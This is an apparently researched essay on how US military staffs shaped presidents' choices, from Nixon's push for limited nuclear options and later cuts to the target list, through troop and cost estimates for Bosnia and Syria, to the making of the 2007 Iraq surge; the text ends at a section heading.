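Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon for his first briefing on the war plan on 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration. The briefing startled him and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, partly because they could not imagine using any of the options in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) gives the size of each option in 1971.

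| Option | Main targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | The same, plus other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All of these, plus cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, plus cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military forces outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |

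Kissinger soon began asking for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs replied in a 1969 report that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote on the covering memo, "What does this mean?" In July he commissioned a study of how the forces could respond to a limited Soviet attack, but the formal request mentioned neither the SIOP nor smaller options. The study concluded that American command centres were too vulnerable and not capable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

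In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Omaha to learn about the nuclear war plan, the SIOP. General Bruce Holloway, the head of the Strategic Air Command, reported to Washington that the briefings had gone well and that the briefers had "deliberately" avoided certain aspects of the plan. This is unusually direct evidence of a staff withholding information from the White House. When Kissinger raised the "horror strategy" with Nixon that July, the president showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study.

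The work that finally led to a change began in the Pentagon in early 1972, when the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked John Foster, his director of research and engineering, to lead a panel on the war plans. The panel proposed adding selective and limited attacks to the existing massive ones. Kissinger then ordered an interagency review, also led by Foster, which reported in June 1973.

The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* states that the smallest option in recent versions of the plan used 2,500 warheads. Regional commanders had contingency plans for limited use, and the planning system could generate more, but no national policy defined the purpose of limited attacks. The working group accepted the Pentagon's judgment that the forces already programmed for fiscal year 1974 could carry out the new policy "to a useful degree". Detailed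 planning would take about 24 months.

Power's successors at the Strategic Air Command had been waiting for a formal instruction to design limited options. In April 1973 its new head, General John Meyer, told a visiting arms-control official that this would require a presidential directive. Nixon and Kissinger had by then been complaining about the plan for more than four years, but the White House had not issued a directive. In August Kissinger called it "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people. He told the Joint Chiefs to start work as if the president had already signed the directive.

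In January 1974 Nixon signed the directive, which called for a wide range of limited options that would show an enemy both seriousness and restraint. In April James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, issued detailed employment guidance that defined four types of attack: major, selected, regional and limited. It gave only general instructions for limited attacks, perhaps because plausible examples were hard to devise. A new SIOP followed in early 1976, roughly when the working group had predicted, but the president still had few limited options he could use. According to Burr, those arrived in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

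### Which delays came from physics

In 1961 the technical case against flexibility was strong. The White House memo records that planners gave the average weapon about a 57% chance of arriving and exploding. If failures were independent, it would take four weapons per target to raise the chance of at least one success to 97%, so even a short list of targets called for a big attack. Bombers held in reserve might be destroyed on their runways, and fallout from attacks on military bases would spread beyond them.

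But somebody also had to decide how much certainty was enough. A 75% standard takes two weapons like these for each aim point, a 90% standard takes three and a 95% standard takes four. Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75% for delivery to the target. The resulting plan averaged 85%, Burr reports. The Army, the Navy and several regional commanders complained of overkill. Admiral Roy Johnson, a deputy director of the Omaha staff, later said that the Strategic Air Command liked overkill because "it created the need for more forces, for a larger budget." Johnson was a Navy officer describing the Air Force's motives, so his account deserves some skepticism, but it fits the Navy's objections at the time.

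Some of the physical obstacles shrank more than others. Missile submarines gave the United States a force that could survive an attack, which met Lemnitzer's main condition for holding weapons back. Command centres remained vulnerable, so an attack could still stop a president's orders from getting through and leave him unable to control the war. Schlesinger argued in 1972 that limited strikes needed missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, but a year later the working group thought existing forces were good enough to start with.

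Judging by its report, technical limits probably don't explain most of the delay after 1969. If the work needed about two years and no fundamentally new weapons, planners could have finished a first version by about 1971. Five of the seven years between Nixon's briefing and the new plan passed before he signed a directive. The military caused some of that delay by defending the old plan and keeping details from Kissinger, and the White House added to it by sending vague requests and taking so long to turn a complaint into an order.

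Planners also had a respectable reason to go slowly, since a limited nuclear war might not stay limited. Meyer doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than "a few missiles" as limited. Civilians shared the worry. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned that the Soviets could escalate through a misunderstanding, and State Department planners feared that limited options would make leaders overconfident. The working group conceded that there was "no guarantee" of controlling escalation, and thought the risk greater if the attacks hit a superpower's homeland or its nuclear forces. Nobody has tested whether such escalation can be controlled. A planner who believed that any small attack would grow into a large one could sincerely see a limited option as a trap for the president, but the decision whether to take that risk still belonged to the president.

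### What reviewers found inside the plan

By the 1980s presidents had issued the guidance that planners lacked in 1969, so a lack of guidance could no longer explain the plan. According to Burr, the Omaha staff kept producing plans without reference to Jimmy Carter's and Ronald Reagan's instructions on matters such as sparing cities and preparing limited options. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s. Many of the documents are still secret, so this account relies heavily on the people involved.

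The president's guidance could get lost as officials turned it into a war plan. *Nuclear Weapons Targeting Process* (1991), a report by the GAO, whose auditors work for Congress, describes four steps. The president issued broad directions. The secretary of defense turned them into a document of fewer than 20 pages, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expanded that into an annex of about 250 pages, which specified the number of attack options and the purpose of each. The Omaha staff then spent about 18 months choosing targets and assigning weapons. A few officials in the secretary's office oversaw the whole process. The auditors could not see the policy documents, so they could not check that the process worked as described.

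Franklin Miller, a Pentagon civilian, examined the war plan with his colleague Gil Klinger in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2020 review of *The Bomb*, Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear planning. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* reports that they found three Soviet targets close enough together for one weapon to destroy them all. The plan assigned a separate weapon to each because the people responsible worked from separate instructions. A division of labour in which nobody sees the whole plan can produce this kind of excess without anyone intending to deceive the president. Kaplan said in an interview carried by the radio station WKAR that even officers on the Joint Chiefs' staff in Washington did not fully understand what the planners in Omaha were doing.

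The largest review ran from November 1989 to the spring of 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians had removed more than 1,000, and perhaps more than 2,000, of about 8,500 targets. If the larger figure is right, around half of those removed were in Eastern Europe, where the Warsaw Pact was dissolving. Others, such as reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts, had never made much sense as targets. The team also challenged the rules for assigning four or more weapons to a single important target.

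Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's article on Kaplan's book credits Miller and his fellow civilians. The Los Angeles Times reported that military leaders had asked for the review, while the GAO wrote that the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs started it together. These accounts are compatible if civilians did most of the investigating and senior officers backed them.

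One of those officers was General Lee Butler, who took over the Strategic Air Command in January 1991. He had helped direct nuclear policy in a previous job on the Joint Staff, but he recalls in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that he never had access to the whole war plan until the day he took command, almost thirty years after he joined the Air Force. He found 12,500 targets and decided to examine every one. He also learned that the planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation, so their estimates had understated the damage each option would do.

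By the time he retired in 1994, the list had fallen to 3,000. His starting figure is well above the newspaper's 8,500, and neither source explains its count. The collapse of the Soviet bloc and new arms treaties would have shortened the list anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the cut came from better scrutiny.

Butler's most serious criticism concerned timing. Official policy assumed that the United States could absorb a first wave of attacks before responding, but Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, quotes Butler as saying that the commanders had built something that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first enemy warhead landed. A president would have needed far more will to hold back than to approve the launch. Butler had rehearsed his own part in that decision every month. In these exercises, he could be called at any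 hour and asked what response he would recommend to the president, and he had to stay within three rings of a telephone.

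## Troop and cost estimates for Bosnia and Syria

Presidents considering intervention in Bosnia in the 1990s and in Syria after 2011 had more options than Kennedy did in 1961. Their advisers could describe air strikes, no-fly zones, safe areas and ground forces of several sizes. The argument was mostly about the troop and cost estimates for these options. Critics thought the military had set the estimates high enough to rule the options out.

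### Four hundred thousand troops for Bosnia

War broke out in Bosnia in 1992 as the country left Yugoslavia. The Bosnian Serbs, who wanted a state of their own, had inherited most of the Yugoslav army's equipment there. They shelled the capital, Sarajevo, for more than three years and killed over 10,000 of its people, according to *Bosnia, 1995* (Schinella, 2017).

The best-known estimate of the force needed to stop the war in Bosnia is 400,000 troops. Davidson and colleagues write that 1992 estimates of this size "paralyzed" the Clinton administration. Historians usually attribute the figure to Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, an assistant to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and take it to mean a force that could impose a ceasefire on the whole country. An index entry in the Congressional Record, *McCaffrey, Barry R* (1992), dates his Senate testimony on Bosnia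 to 11 August 1992, when George H. W. Bush was still president. Dissent's *Paying for the Powell Doctrine* reports that Powell himself thought stopping the fighting would take 250,000 troops. Because the two figures are so far apart for much the same task, they were probably rough judgments rather than the product of finished plans.

Powell argued publicly against limited force. In September 1992 he told the New York Times, "As soon as they tell me 'surgical,' I head for the bunker." His article in the same newspaper the next month, "Why Generals Get Nervous", criticised experts who recommend a little bombing and then, when it fails, a little escalation. Bush did not want to intervene, so Powell was defending the administration's policy. But he was also making it harder to adopt the air strikes that Bill Clinton, who was running against Bush, had called for.

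In private, Powell made the same case with numbers. General Howell Estes, director of operations on the Joint Staff from 1994 to 1996, gave a second-hand account in Frontline's *Interview with General Howell Estes*. He understood Powell to have advised that any force would have to be large and decisive. Officials who saw the numbers expected many casualties and looked for another solution.

Clinton's officials found Powell hard to argue with. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, recalled that he could seem like the only "grown-up" in the room. According to Powell's memoir, she asked him what the point was of having such a superb military if the country could not use it. Clinton was also in a weak position to challenge the chiefs' figures. Davidson and colleagues report that the chiefs had effectively threatened to resign over his plan to let gay people serve openly.

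Powell and other officers based their objections to intervening in Bosnia on views that predated the war there. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense, set six conditions for using force: a vital interest, a clear intention of winning, defined objectives, continual reassessment of the size of the force, support from Congress and the public, and no other means left. Powell later updated them into what became known as the Powell doctrine. Estes carried a copy of Weinberger's conditions in his briefcase for ten years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should US Fight War in Bosnia?* pointed out in September 1992 that a Pentagon statement from 1986 already read like a case against sending troops there.

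The doctrine also affected the estimates. A planner who believes that only overwhelming force works will estimate the cost of an overwhelming force, and a president may mistake that figure for a neutral measure of what the mission requires.

Officers disagreed about what military force could achieve. McCaffrey told senators in April 1993 that he saw "no military solution", the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. At the same hearing, Marine Major General John Sheehan said he had trouble seeing what would follow air strikes. Air Force Major General Michael Ryan said bombing alone would fail unless the Serbs believed ground troops would come next. The head of the Air Force, General Merrill McPeak, testified the same day and was more confident about air power. The United States Institute of Peace, in a briefing for a congressional commission, also judged the Serbs vulnerable from the air, especially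 when they moved heavy equipment by road.

### Smaller missions and smaller figures

Civilians in the Pentagon also produced some weak estimates. In March 1993 the secretary of defense's office drafted a paper on lifting the siege of Sarajevo. It survives with a critique by intelligence officials, the DCI Interagency Balkan Task Force's *Evaluation of Revised OSD Paper on "Lifting Siege of Sarajevo"* (1993). The drafters reused troop figures from two existing peace proposals rather than making their own estimate. The worst case in one of those proposals was a division of 15,000 to 20,000 troops. The drafters also assumed that every side would comply, which they called "problematical at best".

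The drafters also considered driving the Serb forces back about 30 kilometres, out of artillery range. They wrote that this would mean large-scale combat and that "this approach has not been examined in detail." A president reading the paper would have found no figure for what it would take to break the siege by force. The drafters saw more promise in banning heavy weapons around the city and enforcing the ban from the air, though they expected aircraft to miss some of the weapons and the Serbs to retaliate against UN troops and relief work.

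Most of the figures that followed were for policing a peace agreement. In May 1993 the Pentagon was planning to send as many as 25,000 Americans as the core of a UN force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Urged to Take Case for Bosnia Moves to Public*. By August NATO was planning for 40,000 troops, about half of them American. Robert Gaskin, a former Pentagon planner, said in the Los Angeles Times' *20,000 GIs May Be Sent to Bosnia as Peacekeepers* that keeping 20,000 troops in the field would tie up three divisions, because two would be training to replace the one deployed.

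The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that General John Shalikashvili, whom Clinton had chosen to succeed Powell, told senators in September that 50,000 NATO troops would cost about $4 billion a year. In October the administration set 12 conditions for sending 25,000 Americans. Several would let the troops pull out if the mission became dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Conditions for Bosnia Troops Include Escape Clauses* (1993). The Heritage Foundation's *The Risks of Clinton's Bosnia Peace Plan*, which opposed the mission, put NATO's planning figure at 50,000 to 70,000 heavily armed troops.

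Shalikashvili's force was an eighth the size of the one attributed to McCaffrey, but it had a different job. Even for that job, the CIA (1993) expected UN forces to take on major responsibilities for refugees, civil administration and rebuilding in the areas they occupied.

### What ended the war

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops overran Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, and killed more than 7,700 captured men and boys. On 28 August a mortar bomb killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market, and NATO responded with an air campaign, Operation Deliberate Force. By NATO's count, its aircraft made about 3,500 flights. In less than three weeks the Bosnian Serbs agreed to lift the siege of Sarajevo, and they were willing to make important concessions in peace talks.

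The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia signed a settlement in December, and a peace force of about 54,000 ground troops moved in. About 16,500 Americans served in Bosnia during 1996, and roughly 6,000 more supported them from nearby, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia* (2002). Estes remembered more than 50,000 Americans, which was about the size of the whole force.

The peace force was close in size to the 1993 estimates. The short bombing campaign doesn't show that the 1992 figure was inflated, because nobody in 1995 tried to impose a ceasefire by invading. The peace force arrived after the parties had signed a peace agreement, and Estes said that going in to fight would have taken substantially more troops.

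The ground war had changed too. The Bosnian government had no organised army when the fighting started, but by mid-1995 it had some 230,000 men, though they were still short of tanks and artillery. Tens of thousands of well-equipped Croatian soldiers had joined the war against the Bosnian Serbs, whose army was losing men to desertion. Schinella concludes that the bombing was only one of several pressures on the Serbs and probably not the most important.

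Limited force also had a poor record until then. Starting in April 1993, NATO flew more than 109,000 sorties over 970 days in an operation that began by enforcing a no-fly zone and had little effect on the course of the war. When NATO bombed two ammunition bunkers in May 1995, the Serbs took more than 400 UN personnel hostage. At Srebrenica, two Dutch jets destroyed only one tank. Ryan had told senators that bombing needed a ground threat behind it, and Croatian and Bosnian troops were providing that threat by the time he commanded the air campaign that worked.

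Powell's case against limited force hardly allowed for a campaign like this one, in which aircraft helped other countries' armies. But it is hard to say he should have foreseen it in 1992, when neither army was ready.

Staying out had also become a worse option than it was in 1992. The Moscow Times' *US Offers Troops to Aid UN Pullout* reported that the United States had offered ground troops to cover a withdrawal of the UN force, and that the plans included a rescue under hostile conditions. After that offer, doing nothing might have put Americans in Bosnia anyway. This made intervention more attractive even to someone who believed all of the military's estimates.

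### Two years of planning for Syria

The circular planning problem, in which officers wait for a goal and civilians wait for options, lasted more than two years over Syria. The Pentagon began expedited crisis planning in March 2011, as the country began to fall apart. Davidson and colleagues cite a study by an Army major, Sean Carmody, who found that the White House never formally stated an intention to intervene. As a result, no organisation could plan for the government as a whole. The National Security Council staff kept asking for new options because senior civilians were reluctant to commit to one. Many existing plans became useless as the political conditions they depended on disappeared.

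The options became public because of a Senate dispute. At a hearing in July 2013, Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, refused to give his personal opinion on what the United States should do. Senator John McCain, who wanted the United States to do more, said he would put a hold on Dempsey's nomination for another term, according to *Dempsey Reluctantly Details Syria Options* (2013). On 18 July, Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked for an unclassified assessment. Dempsey (2013) answered the next day with a three-page letter describing five options.

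| Option | US forces | Cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and advise the opposition | Several hundred to several thousand troops, in safe areas outside Syria | $500 million a year at first | Extremists gain capabilities; attacks across the border or by insiders; association with war crimes |
| Limited strikes from a distance | Hundreds of aircraft, ships, submarines and supporting units | Billions, depending on duration | The regime disperses its forces; retaliation; civilian casualties |
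| No-fly zone | Hundreds of aircraft, plus intelligence, electronic warfare and refuelling | $500 million at first, averaging up to $1 billion a month over a year | Loss of aircraft and a need for rescue teams; little effect on a regime that relies on artillery |
| Buffer zones near Turkey or Jordan | A limited no-fly zone and thousands of ground troops, possibly based outside Syria | Over $1 billion a month | As for the no-fly zone; shelling of crowded refugees; extremists use the zones as bases |
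| Control of chemical weapons | A no-fly zone, strikes by hundreds of aircraft, ships and submarines, and thousands of special operations and other ground troops | Well over $1 billion a month | As for the no-fly zone, plus American troops on the ground; extremists could still get some weapons |

Dempsey's cost estimates are hard to compare because he gave them in different units. Over a year, training would cost $500 million and a no-fly zone as much as $12 billion. The two options below the no-fly zone in the table would cost more, partly because they also include a no-fly zone.

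He also said that strikes would significantly weaken the regime over time and that a no-fly zone would nearly end its ability to bomb opposition strongholds. But he warned that the United States might empower extremists if the regime collapsed with no viable opposition to replace it, and that "deeper involvement is hard to avoid."

### A menu or a price list

Davidson and colleagues describe the letter as the short, clear document that many civilians had been waiting for, with a different outcome for each option. They recommend it as a model for rough estimates early in a crisis. Joyner (2013), in *Dempsey to Senators*, argued that Congress had a right to the chiefs' assessment of costs and benefits. Dempsey did not bypass the president to provide it; he wrote that the White House had already received classified versions of all five options.

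The defence analyst Anthony Cordesman thought the letter was an argument against acting. In *US Options in Syria*, published by the think tank CSIS, he objected that Dempsey had estimated the cost of every kind of action but ignored the consequences of inaction. By his count, the war had killed at least 100,000 people and affected 8.2 million, more than a third of the population. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a staff that wants its proposal approved gains from a bleak forecast of what will happen if the president rejects it. Leaving out that forecast can help a staff that wants the president to refuse.

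Cordesman also examined each estimate. He thought the training figures assumed that the United States would carry the burden alone, although Arab states might provide money and troops. He called the strike option a "straw man" because it was so large. The no-fly zone option assumed an attack on air defences across the whole country, but Syria had offered the Israeli air force minimal resistance since 1982. He proposed protecting only the areas that rebels held or disputed, and attacking artillery and tanks that advanced on them. He also asked whether threats might deter the use of chemical weapons more cheaply than sending thousands of troops to seize them.

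He favoured intervention, and his own argument had weaknesses. He called his alternatives far more affordable but gave no figures for them. He also wrote that the war carried no major risks involving outside powers, but in 2015 Russia began bombing in support of the regime.

Later events partly support each side. In 2014 Congress funded a $500 million programme to train Syrian fighters, and a year later the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, told senators that only four or five of them were fighting. Dempsey had been, if anything, too hopeful about that option. On the other hand, in 2017 Donald Trump ordered a strike of 59 cruise missiles on one Syrian airbase, far smaller than anything in the letter, but it was meant to punish a chemical attack and did not change the course of the war. The largest reduction in Syria's chemical arsenal came from an agreement between the United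 States and Russia in September 2013, two months after Dempsey had described the problem as one for air strikes and ground troops.

Levin had prompted a famous estimate before. In February 2003 he asked General Eric Shinseki, the head of the Army, how many troops Iraq would need, and Shinseki said several hundred thousand. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) argues that Levin, who had voted against the war, wanted a number that would raise doubts about its cost. Shinseki was not responsible for planning the invasion and was extrapolating from his service in the Balkans. The administration avoided giving a figure because opponents would have used it. Politicians can use a public estimate for purposes that have little to do with the officer's reasons for giving it.

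### Why an honest officer estimates high

Huntington defended high estimates as part of an officer's professional duty, writing in *The Soldier and the State* that if an officer errs, "it should be on the side of overstating the threat." Sending too many troops wastes money, but if a commander sends too few, soldiers may die before reinforcements arrive.

Planners can request many more troops than an operation will probably need without wishing to prevent it. In an invented example, an operation is equally likely to need any number of troops between 10,000 and 50,000, and each soldier too few does nine times as much harm as each soldier too many. The best request is then 46,000, which would be enough nine times out of ten and is about 50% more than the average need of 30,000.

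The president can still be misled if he mistakes 46,000 for the most likely figure. He would do better to ask how likely the mission is to succeed with 46,000 troops and how much less likely with 30,000. The answers would also separate the planner's forecast from the planner's tolerance for risk, which a president is entitled not to share.

The duty of caution doesn't justify leaving the harm of doing nothing out of an estimate. People can die because an estimate overstates the danger of an operation or because it overlooks the danger of staying out.

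### When the advice carries most weight

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts compared military and civilian advice on the use of force and found that military advice swayed presidents most when it opposed force. One likely political reason is that a president who declines to fight when his generals want to can call it prudence, whereas one who uses force against their advice will be blamed for the casualties.

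But the same pattern would appear if presidents simply welcomed advice to do what they already preferred. Barack Obama had shown no appetite for a large intervention in Syria, and *Pentagon Lays Out Options For U.S. Military Effort In Syria*, a news report carried by HRANA, observed that Dempsey's letter underscored the president's reluctance. The letter also did not prevent him from choosing force. On 31 August, six weeks later, Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syria over a chemical attack and would ask Congress to approve. Congress was reluctant, and the agreement with Russia came before it voted. Dempsey's warnings may have added to its doubts, but so did ten years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

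Officers have ways to change a decision besides the estimate. *Crisis of Command* (2021), by the political scientist Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben, argues that military leaders too often limit or engineer civilians' options and carry out presidents' guidance selectively. Brooks had earlier described more open tactics, including appeals to the public, threats to resign and alliances with outside groups. Powell's newspaper article fits her description of a public appeal, even though it supported the sitting president. Dempsey's letter is harder to classify because a Senate committee requested it after he had tried to keep his opinion to himself.

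Sometimes the president wants a discouraging estimate. Frontline's interviewer told Estes a story from Admiral Leighton Smith, who commanded the peace force in Bosnia. During a visit, Clinton asked Smith in front of a large meeting what he thought of using the force to guard mass graves. Smith replied that he would do whatever the president wanted, but that it would take a lot more troops. On his way out, Clinton apologised for putting him on the spot and thanked him for "the perfect answer."

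## The Iraq surge of 2006 and 2007

In Bosnia and Syria, officers gave high estimates for operations that presidents were reluctant to order. George W. Bush had the opposite problem in Iraq in 2006, when he came to want more troops than his commanders would ask for. In January 2007 he ordered an increase of five brigades, known as the surge. White House staff and a retired general had drawn up this option, which his commanders had left out.

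### One option from Baghdad

General George Casey, who took command of the coalition forces in Iraq in 2004, planned to hand security over to Iraqi forces and withdraw American troops as the Iraqis improved. He told Payne that he had been struck by the lack of written guidance on the administration's goals, so he drew up his own plan, and Bush approved each version of it. Philip Zelikow, then a State Department official, summed up the routine as "Baghdad briefs; Washington listens" (quoted in Regan, *Post-9/11 US civil-military relations and control of military strategy*, 2014). In mid-2006 Casey planned to cut the number of combat brigades, each with roughly 4,000 to 5,000 troops, from 14 to five or six by the end of 2007, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Casey's Drawdown Plan* (2006).

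By then Iraq was sliding into civil war. In February al-Qaeda in Iraq, a Sunni group, had bombed a mosque in Samarra to set Sunnis and Shia against each other, and Shia death squads were driving Sunnis out of parts of Baghdad. Hoffman and Crowther's *The Surges in Iraq and Afghanistan* describes two attempts to secure Baghdad. The first began in June with nearly 50,000 soldiers and police, only about 7,200 of them from the coalition. More than 3,400 civilians died in the city in July. The second began in August and added 5,500 coalition troops and 6,000 Iraqis, but violence rose by more than 43% between the summer and October, and the coalition gave up the operation by early November.

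Casey thought the underlying problem was that Iraq's factions had not reconciled, so more American troops would bring temporary relief at best. Bush came to think that the factions could not reconcile until people were safe. The failures in Baghdad did not settle the argument. There had been too few American troops to hold the neighbourhoods they cleared, which fit Bush's view, but many Iraqi units had also failed to turn up or had joined in the sectarian violence, and more American troops would not fix that.

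General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, agreed with Casey's strategy, and so did Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense. The Joint Chiefs doubted that a surge would work and worried that it would overstretch the Army and the Marines, leaving too few forces for a crisis elsewhere. Douglas Lute, then director of operations on the Joint Staff, told Payne that there was "no appetite to surge" among the chiefs or the operational commanders.

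In his memoir *Strategic Reflections*, Casey (2012) describes how Bush came to have so few options. Casey had discussed several courses with Rumsfeld and General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, including a faster handover, small and large reinforcements, withdrawal on a fixed timeline and no change. He presented only the faster handover to Bush. He eventually asked for about 9,000 more troops, made up of two brigades for Baghdad and two Marine battalions for Anbar, a mostly Sunni province in the west.

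Casey writes that he saw his recommendation as one of many the president was reviewing, but that he now thinks he should have offered a wider range himself. He criticized himself more bluntly to Payne: "You idiot, you should have given him several options." He seems to have left out the other options because he had rejected them on the merits, which is a more innocent reason than wanting to trap the president but had the same effect on the president's list.

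### Why Bush waited

That spring, Bush had told his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, that the strategy was not working. In an interview years later, he said that by 12 June, when Casey briefed him at Camp David, he had concluded that it could not work. Yet in July he told reporters that Casey's judgment was the one he relied on.

Payne's explanation is mostly political. Congressional elections were due in November, and leading Democrats were calling for troops to start coming home. If Bush had overruled his generals, some might have resigned or criticised him in testimony to Congress, and the Democrats could have quoted them. Hadley wanted the push for a new strategy to come from the officers. The National Security Council staff sent Casey fifty hard questions about his plan, and in August Bush hinted to him that if Iraqi forces could not do the job, "we will". Casey kept defending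 the plan.

Bush could have ordered Casey to prepare an option with more troops at any time that summer, but he chose not to. His commanders therefore did not strictly limit his choices, though he had reason to fear what they might say if he overruled them. Casey sensed that Bush would have liked more troops, but the president was publicly telling him to decide for himself.

### Where the surge option came from

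The National Security Council staff had tried to start a debate before the summer. At a Camp David meeting, the staff had two outside experts present opposing views. Frederick Kagan, a military historian at the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, argued for more troops, and the other expert argued that the United States could win with fewer. A full review did not follow until late September, and the White House kept it quiet because of the election.

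The New York Times' *Troop 'Surge' Took Place Amid Doubt and Debate* (2008) reported that three aides, Meghan O'Sullivan, Brett McGurk and Peter Feaver, wrote a paper in October that raised the prospect of a troop increase. Hadley's deputy asked another official, William Luti, for a separate study. Luti, a former Navy captain, contacted the Army staff and then proposed sending about five brigades, or 20,000 troops. Hadley gave Pace a copy and asked for his opinion. Hadley hoped that the military would recommend the idea itself, because he did not want to appear to "jam the surge down the throat of the military".

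Other people were reviewing the war at the same time:

- A "Council of Colonels" working for Pace came up with three alternatives: "go big" with more troops, "go long" with more advisers, or "go home". Hoffman and Crowther quote a judgment that layers of bureaucracy then "sanded off the sharp edges" of its analysis.
- Zelikow and a colleague ran a review at the State Department.
- Lieutenant General Raymond Odierno, who was about to become Casey's deputy, did his own before leaving for Iraq.
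- Rumsfeld sent Bush a memo in November that sorted the options into better and worse. It reportedly put a substantial increase in troops among the worse ones.
- The Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel, published 79 recommendations on 6 December. It wanted Iraqis to take over security faster, with more American advisers inside their units.

On 10 November, three days after the election, Bush ordered the departments to carry out a formal joint review. The White House ruled out accepting defeat and withdrawing. A week later Hadley told the officials in charge, "You have got to give the president the option of a surge in forces."

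Jack Keane, a retired four-star general and former deputy head of the Army, had proposed a surge to a Pentagon advisory board in September, and Rumsfeld had turned it down. Keane then worked with Kagan on a plan outside the government, at the American Enterprise Institute, but much of the expertise behind it was military. According to the Washington Examiner's *Choosing Victory* (2006), their group also included a former coalition commander in Afghanistan and officers who had fought in Tal Afar, an Iraqi city where a counterinsurgency campaign had gone well.

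Besides adding American troops, the plan changed their mission. They would protect the people of Baghdad first and hand over to the Iraqis later. In *How a surge can win the war in Iraq* (2006), reposted by the blog Prairie Pundit, Keane and Kagan called for at least 30,000 combat troops for about 18 months and warned that anything else would probably fail. The Brad Blog compared versions of the plan and found that the troop total rose slightly between December and January. According to SourceWatch's *Frederick Kagan*, the final version sent four Army brigades to Baghdad and two Marine regimental combat teams to Anbar.

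| Proposal | Date | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Luti's study | October 2006 | About five brigades, or 20,000 troops |
| Casey's request | December 2006 | Two brigades and two Marine battalions, about 9,000 troops |
| Keane and Kagan's plan, interim version | December 2006 | 31,150 combat troops in two stages |
| Keane and Kagan's plan, final version | January 2007 | About 33,000 troops, 20,000 of them for Baghdad |
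| Bush's decision | January 2007 | Five brigades for Baghdad and more Marines for Anbar; 20,000 troops announced |

Bault's *Beauty Is in the Eye of the Beholder* says the total increase eventually reached about 30,000 troops. Bush's five brigades match the number in Luti's study, but Casey later concluded that the number had come from Keane and Petraeus. Their advice and the staff's had probably mixed by then.

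Outsiders can also bias a list of options. In *Choosing Victory*, Kagan (2007) told Congress that three other courses had been proposed and that "All will fail." He also forecast that defeat would bring regional war, a humanitarian catastrophe and more terrorism. He may have been right, but a think tank with its own plan, like a military staff, benefits from a bleak forecast for the alternatives.

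### How Bush brought the chiefs along

Keane outlined the plan to Bush in December at a White House meeting of five outside experts. History News Network's *Frederick Kagan*, which reprints a magazine report, quotes an adviser who called the president's reaction "very positive". Hadley later described Keane as an "external validator" for an option the president had already chosen. Bush could say a respected general supported the surge, and the Joint Chiefs could comment on Keane's version without attacking the president's.

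Bush also went to the Pentagon that month to meet the chiefs in their conference room, known as the tank. Rumsfeld had refused to go there, so the visit itself was a courtesy. Bush promised to enlarge the active-duty Army and Marine Corps. The new troops would arrive too late to help with the surge, but the promise addressed the chiefs' fear of wearing out their forces. When they raised the strain of the war, Bush answered that losing in Iraq was the surest way to break the military.

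Payne calls the meeting a "kabuki dance" because Bush had already decided to increase troop numbers. Bush later described it as a practical way to avoid leaks of the chiefs' dissent, which might encourage Republicans in Congress to fight him over war funding. Pace said the president ended up with "his entire military team recommending" a course he was comfortable with. The chiefs' agreement is weak evidence that they thought the surge would succeed, since the promise of a bigger force did not address their doubts about the strategy.

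Bush also replaced his defense secretary and his commander in Iraq. He announced Rumsfeld's departure the day after the election, and Robert Gates took over in December. At the end of that month, Pace told Casey that the White House considered his request "too modest". A few days later, Casey learned that Bush had decided to send five brigades and would nominate Lieutenant General David Petraeus to replace Casey. Petraeus, who had overseen a new Army manual on counterinsurgency, had already told O'Sullivan that he would want "everything we have" in troops.

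Mattingly (2019), in *Purely Military Advice*, sees the change of command as Bush replacing Casey, who had failed to turn the president's goals into a campaign, with a general who could. But Bush did not disgrace Casey, who became head of the Army, and Abizaid was retiring.

The surge was much less developed than the options a president normally gets from the Pentagon. Casey writes that his headquarters had studied the logistics and had "ideas, but no operational plans" for the three brigades beyond his own request. Planners in Iraq wrote those plans in February and March, after Bush had announced the surge. Casey had also suggested sending the extra brigades one a month, so that his successor could stop the deployments if he did not need them all. That made it less risky to approve the surge before its plans were finished.

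### Feaver's argument and the replies

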